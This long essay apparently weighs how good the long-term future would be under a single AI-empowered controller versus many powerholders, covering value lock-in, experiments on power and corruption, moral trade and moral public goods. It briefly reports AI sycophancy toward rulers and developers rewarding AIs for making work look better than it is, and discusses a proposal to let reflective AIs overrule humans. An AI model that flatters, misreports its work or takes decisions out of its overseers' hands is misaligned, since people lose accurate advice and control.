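Waiting costs surprisingly little, even on a linear view. Each year of delay brings the limit of what anyone can reach, now about 16.5 billion light years away, roughly one light year closer. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of reachable galaxies lost in a year is about

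3 × 1/(16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1/(5.5 billion)

Spending a million years on reflection would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, or 3.6 million out of 20 billion. A controller with a linear view should accept that loss if the reflection would make the future even 0.02% better. Everyone on Earth could live in a common-sense utopia in the meantime, and a controller without rivals wouldn't have to worry about someone else claiming the galaxies first.

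The risk of disaster during the wait matters much more than the lost galaxies. If each year carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting the million years, which is why Ord puts safety first. Advanced AI might shorten the wait by doing in a few years the thinking that would take unaided people far longer. But some controllers would object even to a short wait, because they value later outcomes less. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a good outcome a century from now is worth about 13% as much as the same outcome today.

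### How AI could fix values in place

Past rulers couldn't make their values permanent even when they tried. They died, their successors wanted other things, and their institutions gradually changed or fell to rebels and invaders. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove all these obstacles.

A ruler who writes a constitution and wants it to last could train an AI to understand it and have enforcing it as its goal, then build loyalty to it into every police and military robot. The ruler could store copies of the AI in many places so that no accident destroys them all. As the working AIs learn and change, the ruler could reload the original to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle what the US Constitution means.

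The ruler might also live indefinitely, in a body that no longer ages or as a digital copy. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. New generations needn't bring new values, since whoever designs digital minds can choose what those minds want, and parents may eventually be able to choose what their children want. Such a regime could last without surveillance and terror, because its citizens would sincerely approve of it.

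People could also edit their own beliefs and desires. A zealot might choose to become so certain of a religion that no later evidence could shake the belief. Someone who made themselves want to obey a teacher, and want to keep that desire, would have no reason to reverse the change. Such self-editing may be the most dangerous of the new technologies for a controller, because a single enthusiastic decision could end centuries of reflection.

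A ruler could gain permanent control without having the means for it at the start. Ten secure years might be enough to arrange twenty more, and those twenty enough to arrange another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose, with invented figures, that a regime has a 5% chance of falling in its first period, and that the risk halves in each later period. Its chance of lasting forever is then about 90%. If the risk stayed at 5% per period, the regime would eventually fall.

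Values can also persist because the people in charge never change their minds, even though they could. MacAskill expects a dictator to reflect less than other people do. Moral progress often comes from having to defend one's views in open debate, and a dictator never has to listen to the other side. Well-meaning rulers are also tempted to lock in decent values while they can, because fascists might one day take over if the future is left open.

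A controller could also use the same technology to protect reflection, by having an AI enforce a ten-thousand-year ban on irreversible steps, including edits to the controller's own mind. Herd doubts that someone with secure power would commit to any fixed path, because that means giving up freedom. If he is right, a controller is less likely to lock in their present views deliberately, but also less likely to bind themselves to keep reflecting.

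### Does secure power improve people?

Herd and cousin_it revised their statements in response to each other for about a month, over roughly ten private rounds, and still disagreed. Part of their dispute is about weapons and how widely to spread powerful AI, and the rest is about what absolute power would do to a person.

Herd thinks nearly everyone, including most psychopaths, wishes other people more good than harm. He also thinks that circumstances strongly influence how people behave and, over time, what they are like. Past rulers faced terrible circumstances. They could lose their power, their lives and their families at any moment. They depended on other people's labour and land, and their advisers had strong reasons to lie. One Soviet party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple his region's meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled it for years.

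A controller with loyal, superintelligent AI would be safe and well informed, and could make everyone else rich at no noticeable cost. Herd concludes that competing for power corrupts people but holding it securely "purifies" them, meaning that they would gradually make their beliefs and values more coherent. This is good if their values are good on balance and very bad if they are not. He expects most people to end up wanting freedom and wellbeing for everyone, while keeping a lot of resources for their own projects.

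Herd puts the chance of a good to very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance of a horrible one, under the people most likely to gain control, at 1–10%. These are personal guesses, and he says he could find hardly any analysis to base them on. His standard is also undemanding, since he counts an outcome as good if the people living in it and most thoughtful people today would approve of it. A common-sense utopia would meet that standard even if it were worth very little on a linear view.

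cousin_it thinks that rulers have usually treated people worse the more power they had over them. King Leopold II was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so his character alone can't explain the difference. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a controller with an automated economy would have no such motive. cousin_it's other example is the early United States, which did not need the labour of Native Americans and treated them terribly anyway. Herd answers that settlers wanted their land.

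Greed was certainly important in both cases, so neither can show what power does to people who already have everything. But a controller might still have a use for more. If the controller's projects can absorb any number of galaxies, every star left to other people is one those projects can't use. cousin_it also raises dangers that don't depend on greed. A ruler might design new creatures that are more pleasing than humans and lose interest in humans, or try to remake everyone according to a religion or ideology.

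Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written about the dangers of a single dominant AI project, offers a different explanation of why power corrupts. People of roughly similar power depend on one another, which steers them towards behaviour that others can accept. Power insulates its holder from that influence. His explanation and Herd's can both account for why so many rulers behaved badly, but they have opposite implications for a controller. Security should help if fear and rivalry caused most of the bad behaviour, as in Herd's explanation, but a controller would be at greater risk of corruption than any past ruler if the cause was no longer needing anyone's approval.

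Some of Herd's readers doubted that a comfortable ruler would grow at all. One commenter argued that people often improve because something has gone wrong in their lives, and that they do the hard work of changing themselves only after easier distractions fail. Advanced AI would supply endless distractions. The commenter imagined giving absolute power to a three-year-old who matures only on request, with no particular reason to expect that the child would become a wise adult.

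Herd could reply that a controller has unlimited time, so even a small chance each year of deciding to become wiser is enough. But if some choices are irreversible, it matters which comes first. Let g be the yearly chance that the controller begins serious moral growth, and h the yearly chance that they do something that rules it out, such as making themselves certain of a religion. If both stay constant and are small, the chance that growth comes first is about

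g/(g + h)

With g at 1% and h at 0.5%, this is about 67%. With g at 0.1% and h unchanged, it falls to 17%, however long the controller lives. Nobody knows either number. Herd's case requires serious reflection to be much more attractive than irreversible mistakes. His reasons for thinking so are that a controller would be curious, would hear critics call them a tyrant, and would probably ask the AI whether the critics had a point. These guesses are plausible for some people, but they fit a thoughtful person who enjoys arguments better than they fit most people.

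Herd's more modest claim, that a controller need only tell the AI to make life better for people, is easier to believe because it doesn't require anyone's values to change. But it leaves out the part of his argument that could have supported expecting a mostly-great future on a fussy view. On such a view, few futures are mostly great, and a controller who never reflects has little chance of reaching one.

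### Who ends up in control

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson argues that people who seize power are more likely than others to have the "dark triad" traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. MacAskill adds sadism to the list. Davidson also sees some merit in Herd's point that many such people behave badly because it gets them something, and so might behave better once they had everything they wanted.

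Herd believes that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but that such people are overrepresented among the powerful. The chance that one of them wins control depends on how much likelier they are to win it than other people. If they make up 1% of people and each is ten times as likely to win, the chance is about 9%, which is near the top of Herd's range. If each is fifty times as likely, the chance is about 34%.

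The psychologist Dacher Keltner's research, as summarised in Dorf on Law's *Avoiding the Perils of Power* (2016), suggests that decent people are more likely than megalomaniacs to gain power in many settings, because groups prefer to give power to those who will use it for the common good. But Keltner also finds that power then makes these people more self-regarding. His first finding offers only limited reassurance about AI, since it depends on other people having a choice, and someone with an army of loyal AI agents could take power without anyone's approval.

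### What experiments on power have found

Experimenters can separate what power does to people from what kind of people seek it by assigning power at random, which is harder to do with historical evidence. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) did this with real money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. Their first experiment had 478 business students in Switzerland, of whom 162 became leaders. Each leader divided money between themselves and either one or three anonymous followers in the same room. Leaders could keep a default split, give up a little to make it more equal, or take extra, in which case the followers lost six points for every five the leader gained. Some leaders could also take much more at the same rate.

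An estimated 39% of leaders with one follower and no greedier option took extra. The estimate was about 60% for leaders with either more followers or the greedier option, and 78% for those with both.

The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule that they had endorsed themselves. Before anyone became a leader, the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose taking extra. Then 168 leaders made fifteen decisions each. Bendahan and colleagues gave 72 of them two more followers after the fifth decision and the greedier option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not originally approved of taking extra, 47% of those whose power stayed low never took extra in the last ten decisions, compared with only 19% of those who gained power. Students who scored higher on a personality measure of honesty took less at the start, but this trait didn't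 protect them from the effect of power.

These leaders were secure in a limited sense, because nobody could retaliate or identify them. Fear of losing power therefore can't explain their behaviour, which is a problem for Herd's argument. But they could enrich themselves only by taking from others, which a controller with billions of galaxies might not need to do. The experiment also changed more than power. A leader with three followers took 20 points from each instead of 60 from one, which may feel less cruel, and the greedier option tripled what the leader could gain. Some of the effect may come from greater temptation or from spreading the harm across more people.

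Power also affects people differently. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) combined a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment, and measured how important being moral was to each person's sense of self, known as moral identity. When people felt powerful, those with a strong moral identity acted less selfishly and became more aware of the moral side of a decision, while those with a weak one acted more selfishly and became less aware of it.

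Judging by its title, *Highly identified power-holders feel responsible* reports a similar result about people who identify with the group they control. In their review *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis (2015) note that power usually brings a sense of entitlement but doesn't always have bad consequences, and that it frees people to express themselves. If power mostly brings out traits people already have, the choice of controller matters even more than Herd allows.

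CEIBS's *Does power corrupt the mind?* describes earlier studies in which people who gained power tended to switch from judging actions by rules to judging them by outcomes when the switch would benefit them. A controller with the same tendency could reflect at length and still keep reaching convenient conclusions.

Many other experiments on power use weaker methods. Researchers often use priming, in which they ask students to remember a time when they had power over someone. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* gives the example of a study of how freely students drew alien creatures. Participants may guess what the researcher expects and act accordingly, and for this reason Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, urge the field to move beyond priming. Results also vary. *Social and Personal Power* reports that priming had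 no effect on behavioural approach (roughly, readiness to pursue rewards) compared with a control group, and suggests that this was because the instructions had changed. Many attempts to repeat famous priming results in social psychology have failed.

Bendahan and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people real power over real money, but even their results are only weak evidence about a controller of the whole future. The leaders in their second experiment were students who earned $59 on average and gave up their power when the experiment ended. A controller might hold power for centuries, with no equals and with better advice than anyone has ever had. Years of deference could make people far more selfish than an hour in a laboratory does, or the effect could disappear once there was nothing left to gain. The experiments are a reason to doubt that security alone makes people generous,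 but they don't justify a confident prediction in either direction.

### Honest advice, if the controller wants it

Herd says an honest AI would correct a ruler whom nobody else can correct. He accepts that present AI is highly sycophantic, meaning it tells people what they want to hear, and he blames how developers train it to be useful. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become too flattering. But Herd expects the problem to shrink as AI improves, because a system that can devise new technology and strategy must be good at telling truth from imagination.

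That is good reason to expect the AI to know the truth, but little reason to expect it to tell the controller. An obedient AI will flatter anyone who asks for flattery, and training could also produce flattery that nobody asked for. Davidson warns that, as AIs become superhuman, developers may increasingly reward them for making their work look better than it is.

cousin_it expects rulers to insist on an AI that never second-guesses them, because rulers have always preferred yes-men. As a recent example, cousin_it mentions the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what it does. Surrounded by agreement, a ruler might slowly come to see other people as less important or less real. Herd replies that a controller would have to ask for flattery explicitly and would remember having done so, unlike ordinary self-deception, which people mostly don't notice. But he also concedes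 that leaders tend to collect flatterers, double down on bad decisions and avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and that this could lead them to demand flattery from the AI as well. They might not need to ask for it all at once. A ruler could request a gentler tone one year and fewer unwelcome reports the next, without ever making a decision that felt like self-deception.

Even an AI that never lies could influence where reflection leads. The commenter who imagined the three-year-old suggested that an AI might keep pointing out contradictions in the ruler's views and offering to help resolve them, which would push the ruler towards a systematic moral theory. Another AI might correctly tell the same ruler that studying Confucianism or Christianity would make them happier. Both would be giving true and useful advice, but they might lead to very different futures. Whoever trained the adviser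 could therefore strongly influence the controller's eventual values, perhaps without intending to.

### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

A controller who distrusted their own judgement could go beyond asking for advice and hand decisions to AIs. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. These AIs would study ethics carefully and change their minds when the arguments were good enough, rather than simply preserve today's values. They would pursue whatever is objectively good, if anything is, and otherwise look for a compromise among the views people would hold after reflection.

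Before the handover, the proposal requires strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, that their preferences are stable, and that they are excellent at philosophy and far more intelligent than people. They should also have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company, and be unwilling to lock in their current views. The essay is about society as a whole, which might make the handover gradually by giving digital minds political rights, but a single controller could simply order it.

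Bentham's Bulldog thinks that keeping humans in charge, even with excellent AI advice, would lose most of the future's value, because people rarely act on moral conclusions that are strange or demanding. Many people who decide that eating meat is wrong still eat it, and few would accept an AI's advice to reorganise the galaxy for the sake of wild animals. Letting humans overrule a wiser AI would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best world, and that a world without such guidance, which is the default, would have less than 10% of that, or under 1% of the best world's value.

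A serious problem with the chess comparison is that ethics has no agreed set of correct answers to check an AI against, whereas anyone can see who wins a chess game. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Philosophers could recognise clear arguments and catch mistakes, but they disagree about population ethics, so they couldn't confirm that an AI had the right answer. An AI that was merely very persuasive might do just as well in such a test.

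Another worry is that whoever can alter the AIs' goals would control everything the AIs control. The essay's safeguards include an international project to build the AIs and a rule that models from several rival companies must agree on a plan before governments act on it. Neither would help much under a single controller, who could choose all the models and retrain any that disagreed. The objection that a handover would take decisions away from humanity is weaker in this case, since nearly everyone would already have lost their say.

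A handover also depends on the controller's motives. Someone who cares about particular people or causes, but not about doing whatever turns out to be best, has little reason to let an AI overrule them. The proposal would make the most difference for a controller who had good intentions and knew that their judgement was poor.

That controller would still have to decide when to hand over. Handing over too early might lock in an AI's mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that leaving humans in charge can also be irreversible, and proposes a legal process through which people could take power back. But this process would work only if the AIs continued to respect it, whereas a controller who waits can still hand over later. Bentham's Bulldog also expects that within 500 years people will know whether they have solved alignment. Waiting that long would lose only about one in eleven million of the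 reachable galaxies. The greater danger is that the controller would lock in their own views during the wait. If the chance of this were 0.1% each year, it would be 39% over 500 years.

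## What do many powerholders with different values gain by dealing with one another?

People who share power can do better, even without becoming wiser, by making deals in which each side gives up something it cares little about for something it cares about a lot. A single controller has nobody to deal with, so the value lost under central control depends partly on how much such deals could achieve.

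### Trades between moral views

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty, but he eats meat and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that he will give up meat if she gives 1% of her income to the poor. Paul accepts a little inconvenience and gets several hundred dollars a year for his cause, while Victoria roughly doubles the amount of animal suffering she prevents. Both think the deal makes the world better, even though neither has changed their moral views.

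Ord defines moral trade as trade that differences in the parties' moral views make possible. It can work even between opponents. For example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one for gun control. Since the donations would roughly cancel out, both would rather send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The deal can still work if they have some disagreement about the facts. If each thinks their own side spends money twice as well as the other, each expects the two donations to leave their side $500 ahead. They should still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) formalizes the idea and describes such deals as turning zero-sum games into positive-sum ones.

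So far, few people trade like this. In the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, thousands of voters used websites to offer vote swaps. In 2000, for example, a supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to pair donations meant for opposing parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades, apparently because of legal doubts.

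One obstacle is that Victoria has to trust that Paul is keeping to his diet and that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Contracts can help with the first but not the second. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) suggests further reasons why opposing campaigns don't cancel their spending. Each side may overrate its own effectiveness, and some donors may care more about showing loyalty than about changing policy. Superintelligent AI could check whether people keep their promises and make unbreakable contracts, but it would help less with donors who want to show loyalty.

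### Dividing up the universe

Tomasik imagines two groups racing to build an AI that could take over everything: deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each group has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. Under a compromise, the welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and both groups might value the result at about 60. They have to agree before the race ends, because a winner who already has everything gains nothing from a compromise.

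The gains can be far larger when the two sides want different places, as when most people are content with the Milky Way and a small group wants as much wellbeing as possible. Say the small group is 1% of the population and starts with 1% of every reachable galaxy. If the group can use only that share, the future is worth about 0.01 by its standard. Suppose it trades its share of the Milky Way for everyone else's shares of all the other galaxies. The group then has all but one of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, and the future is worth almost 1 by its standard. The other 99% have all of the only galaxy they wanted. Forethought compares this to a rich collector who owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but ends up with most of the coins with Julius Caesar's portrait, because nearly all their owners would rather have the money.

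Other differences make trade worthwhile. One group may need rocky planets to live on, while another needs stars to power its computers. People who want to benefit those alive today will pay more for resources they can use soon, while more patient people can wait. Some will accept a claim on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled, while others will want something certain. People may also care about different goods. If most owners are indifferent to the welfare of digital minds and improving it is cheap, a minority who care could pay them to do it. Trade between investors who expect different things to happen is common today, but it may become less so because they would disagree less with superintelligent advice.

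How the two sides divide the gains depends on their power. Tomasik considers a version of the race in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. He uses a standard rule from bargaining theory, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Under that deal, the ecologists get about 88 instead of the 80 they would expect from racing, and the welfarists get about 34 instead of 20. Wild animals have nothing to trade, so they benefit only if someone with power cares about them.

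Distance makes deals hard to enforce. A parliament at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would wait about 110 million years for each reply from its furthest members. It would also struggle to check whether remote members had kept a deal. Tomasik therefore thinks it would be easiest to make a deal before the first probes leave, either to divide the territory or to send the same cargo everywhere.

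### When both sides want everything

These deals work because at least one side values some resources more than others. If both sides' values are linear in resources and neither cares where or when it gets them, each side loses as much value by giving up one galaxy as by giving up the next. Tomasik's example is a contest between an agent that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. If the paperclip agent has a two-thirds chance of winning everything, it is indifferent between fighting and taking two-thirds of the resources for certain.

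Two powerholders with different values can gain by producing a hybrid good, which serves both views at once. Their views are resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each owns half the galaxies, and each would value a future in which all the galaxies went to their own favourite use at 1. Without a deal, each values the future at 0.5, assuming that neither sees any value in what the other does. If the hybrid good gives each of them a fraction h of the value of their favourite use, and they produce it everywhere, each values the future at h. The deal is worthwhile only if h is above 0.5, and even a perfect hybrid, with h = 1, just doubles the value. A hundredfold gain for everyone would require a hundred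 equal owners and one good that was nearly ideal for all of them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) says such a good is unlikely to exist in most cases.

Even an h above 0.5 may be rare. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that very few uses of matter are at least half as valuable as the best one, a single use would pass that mark on two different views only by luck. If instead many uses are nearly as good as the best, hybrids should be common but less needed.

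Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. Suppose Annie and Bob both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Claudia can probably make a deal with either of them, but no single act of worship can satisfy both Annie and Bob. Two utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best could face the same problem.

Without a hybrid, the value of the future on a linear view depends on how much of the universe that view's supporters own. People with modest wants will sell their distant galaxies, so those with linear preferences will own most of the universe. Forethought roughly guesses that if 1 in N people have altruistic preferences, such people make up about 10 in N of those with approximately linear ones. Suppose one person in a thousand is an altruist and, generously, that all the altruists hold the correct view.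 They would end up with about 1% of the universe, and the future would be worth about 0.01. A single controller picked at random would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an altruist, for an expected value of about 0.001. Trade is ten times better in this example but still leaves 99% of the value unrealised.

### A good that everyone values a little

Powerholders whose top priorities have nothing in common may still share a lower priority. Forethought's essay on moral diversity suggests that they could fund it together, and the essay on moral public goods models how. In its model, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with either an idiosyncratic good, such as copies of themselves, or a consensus good, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Everyone values their own idiosyncratic good a thousand times as much as the consensus good and cares almost nothing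 for anyone else's.

Left to themselves, all of them make copies, and each gets 1 unit of value. If all of them switch to the consensus good, each gets

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000

Each powerholder is a thousand times better off by their own standards, even though none of them cares much about the consensus good. A single controller with the same tastes and all million galaxies would make copies, because that would yield a million units, while the consensus good would yield only a thousand.

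The economist Milton Friedman observed in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty provided that everyone else did. Christiano named such causes "moral public goods" in the LessWrong post *Moral public goods*, which describes an imaginary kingdom of a thousand rich nobles and a million peasants. A dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves. By a noble's own standard, giving away a dollar therefore achieves only a cent's worth of good. A tax that takes a dollar from each noble achieves ten dollars' worth, so the nobles all vote for it, though none of them gives anything voluntarily.

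Forethought's fuller model has 10 billion people, total wealth of $100 trillion and three kinds of goods, each costing $1 a unit. A person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here x is what the person spends on basics such as food and shelter, y is what they spend on their idiosyncratic good, and g is what everyone together spends on the consensus good. People spend each dollar on whatever adds most to u. A dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x), which falls as x rises. A dollar of the idiosyncratic good always adds 0.025, while a dollar that one person spends alone on the consensus good adds 5 × 10⁻¹².

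A single controller buys basics until the value of another dollar spent on them, 1/(2√x), falls to 0.025, which happens at x = $400. The controller spends the rest on the idiosyncratic good, because a dollar spent on the consensus good would add one five-billionth as much value.

If the 10 billion people share the wealth equally but act separately, each has $10,000 and reasons in the same way. Each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on their own idiosyncratic good.

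If they coordinate, everyone else matches each dollar that a person puts into the consensus good, so that dollar adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05, twice as much as a dollar spent on the idiosyncratic good. A dollar spent on basics adds more than 0.05 only up to x = $100, so each person spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the consensus good.

| Who decides | Basics | Idiosyncratic goods | Consensus good |
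|---|---|---|---|
| Single controller | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, coordinating | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination nearly doubles each person's utility, from 260 to 505. But to someone who thinks that only the consensus good has much value, the future improves from about 0 to 0.99. This is why Forethought suggests that how selfish people are may matter less than what they agree on, as long as nearly everyone cares at least a little.

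People who coordinate will fund the consensus good only if their number exceeds the ratio of how much each values the idiosyncratic good to how much each values the consensus good. If each person values the idiosyncratic good five billion times as much, four billion people would put nothing into the consensus good even with perfect coordination. In the first example, any number above a thousand is enough. Forethought finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. These are guesses, since nobody has observed how people allocate resources on the scale of galaxies. The result also depends on preferences being linear, and satiable preferences or fixed budget shares can change it. The model leaves out possible cooperation between a lone controller and similar minds elsewhere in the universe.

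### Why people might not pay

Everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each person gains more by free-riding, or letting the others pay. In the fuller model, a contributor has a utility of 505. Someone who instead spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on their own copies while everyone else contributes has a utility of about 755, because withholding $9,900 barely reduces the $99 trillion total. If everyone does this, each person's utility is 260.

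Moral public goods are especially vulnerable to free riding because nobody can withhold them from people who don't contribute. A harbour can charge ships for using its lighthouse, but nobody can stop someone from being glad that a distant civilisation exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* also covers cases that require restraint, such as limiting pollution. An agreement not to create digital minds that suffer would also require restraint.

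Social pressure can make people contribute in communities of hundreds or perhaps thousands, but probably not among billions. Forethought at first hoped that superintelligent AI would make voluntary contracts work, but became more doubtful after studying them. The obvious candidate is an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough people sign. If it requires everyone's signature, one stubborn or confused person can block it. With a threshold of 90%, signing is worthwhile only for people who think the contract might fail without them.

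In Forethought's model, each signer pays $1 if the contract takes effect. With 1,000 people who value the consensus good 1% as much as their own, the contract succeeds only about 33% of the time, even though success would bring each of them $9 of value. With 100 million people who value it at 0.1%, it succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at 0.001%, it almost always fails, even though success would give everyone $900 of value for $1. (Forethought puts the chance of success here at 0.001%, but its equation gives about 0.1%.) The model allows only one round, in which nobody sees what the others do. Repeated rounds, which Forethought has studied less, might work better.

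Advanced technology could also make free-riding easier. A person who expects to be asked to help pay for a public good could edit their own mind to stop caring about it, and the organisers would then leave them out of the deal. If everyone did this, the deal would collapse and nobody would still hold the value they had shared.

For these reasons, Forethought favours spreading power widely under one government, or a few, that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. Spreading power is not enough on its own, because without such a state, millions of independent owners spend nothing on the consensus good, just as a single controller would. Taxation solves this problem in the model, but a state that can collect 99% of everyone's resources would be very tempting to seize, and whoever seized it would become a single controller.

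People may also lack the preferences the model needs. A reader of Christiano's post asked why countries coordinate so much on pollution and infectious disease and so little on foreign aid, if their citizens share a wish to end extreme poverty. The reader suspected that people give mainly to feel or look like good people. The comparison weakens the model less than it seems to, because pollution and disease also harm the countries that coordinate, and the reader later acknowledged the World Bank and the target of giving 0.7% of national income as examples of coordination on aid. But if the suspicion is right, people may not value the consensus good itself even slightly, in which case multiplying that value by ten billion would still give zero.

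### Deals that leave most of the value behind

A minority can trade for galaxies only if the majority lets it use them as it likes. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, even though a minority values them highly and they are arguably not very harmful to society. A future majority might likewise ban the experiences that matter most just because it finds them strange. The timing of a bargain also matters. People who are still fairly poor may settle for comfort and security, but once they are rich, their remaining preferences may be linear in resources and much harder to satisfy.

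Coalitions may also form around something narrower than the consensus good. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a nationalist who values a unit of their own copies at 1, a unit of benefit to their nation at 0.01 and a unit of the consensus good at 0.0001. Working with a billion fellow nationalists gives them 10⁹ × 0.01 = 10 million for each unit they contribute, while working with all 10 billion people gives them 10¹⁰ × 0.0001 = 1 million, so they will choose their nation. In general, people prefer the smaller group when its size times the value they place on its good exceeds the same product for the larger group. The galaxies may then fill with rival national monuments, which are less idiosyncratic than copies of one person but still far from what everyone values.

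Something isn't valuable just because people agree on it. They might agree to leave vast regions of space as nature reserves, which would add nothing if empty space has no value. They might also agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would be worse than if they had each separately made happy copies of themselves. Forethought doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. A more likely failure is that humans agree to create human-like minds when other minds could have had far more joy or freedom from the same resources. Bargaining also creates bad incentives. Ord notes that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop, and outright extortion is a more dangerous version of the same thing.

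A deal can make everyone much better off by their own standards and still miss nearly all of the attainable value. Suppose the million galaxy owners all value flourishing but disagree about its best form, and they settle on a version that gives each of them only 1% of the moral value of the version they would have chosen. They now value the agreed good at 1/100,000 of their own copies, but a million galaxies of it still bring each of them 10 units instead of 1. They should all accept, although by each person's moral view the future is worth only about 0.01. Ord argues that people's moral views probably cluster near the correct one, if there is one, so trades that improve the world by those views will usually improve it in fact. That is a good reason to expect trade to improve the future, but on a fussy view, people with nearly correct moral views could still produce a future worth very little.

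## What if the controller wants little?

In the main model of Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, a single controller uses almost all their resources to make copies of themselves, because they never stop wanting more copies. Many people don't seem to want anything without limit. A controller whose wants were satisfied would have to use the remaining galaxies for something else or leave them unused.

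A satiable controller wants a long, safe and interesting life for themselves and the people they love, and can get nearly all of it from a few planets. A controller who is insensitive to scale cares about something larger, such as the welfare of digital minds, but feels much the same about helping a thousand of them as about helping a trillion. An insatiable controller always wants more of something, such as happy people, shrines or copies of themselves. These three types of controller might be hard to tell apart today, because nobody has yet controlled resources on the scale of galaxies.

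### How much is enough?

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. According to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough to make them the richest person in the world. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Between 8% and 39%, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get.

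By this measure, most people have limited wants. But those with unlimited wants tended to value power and success, so they may be more likely to end up in control. If they make up 20% of people and each is five times as likely to become the controller as someone with limited wants, there is a 56% chance that the controller will have unlimited wants.

Some economists replied that Bain and Bongiorno had overlooked evidence from a 16-year American study that people's wants are insatiable, because new wants replace satisfied ones. Bain and Bongiorno re-examined the data in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* and argue that the earlier work used highly selective parts of it. Even if they are right, their respondents were pricing what money buys now, which doesn't include a thousand extra years of life. The respondents were also answering about their own lives, and someone could need only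 $1 million for their own life and still want a universe full of happy people.

### Caring about birds, but not how many

Economists often ask people what they would pay for things no market sells, such as clean beaches. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, Exxon hired researchers to examine whether the answers can be trusted. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people at two shopping malls what they would pay for nets over waste-oil ponds where migrating birds were dying. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group.

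Each group had about 285 usable answers, which varied so widely that the study could have missed a true difference of about $35 between answers for the smallest and largest numbers of birds. It would not have missed a difference anywhere close to proportional to the number of birds. The researchers excluded 29% of responses, mainly because people gave no figure or objected to the exercise, but other ways of cleaning the data led to the same conclusion.

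Economists still disagree about what such results show. One explanation is that people are paying for the warm glow of doing good, which doesn't depend on the number of birds. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* argues that critics have overlooked most of the evidence, and counts more than 30 tests that used separate groups. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, list 13 possible explanations, several of which are compatible with people caring about scale. They also surveyed Norwegians about Arctic oil spills. Households would pay an average of 1,086 kroner a year to prevent a small spill and 1,869 to prevent a very large one that would soil 80 times as much coastline. The difference was small partly because respondents thought large spills less likely. With the probabilities equalised, the figures were 1,020 and 2,394.

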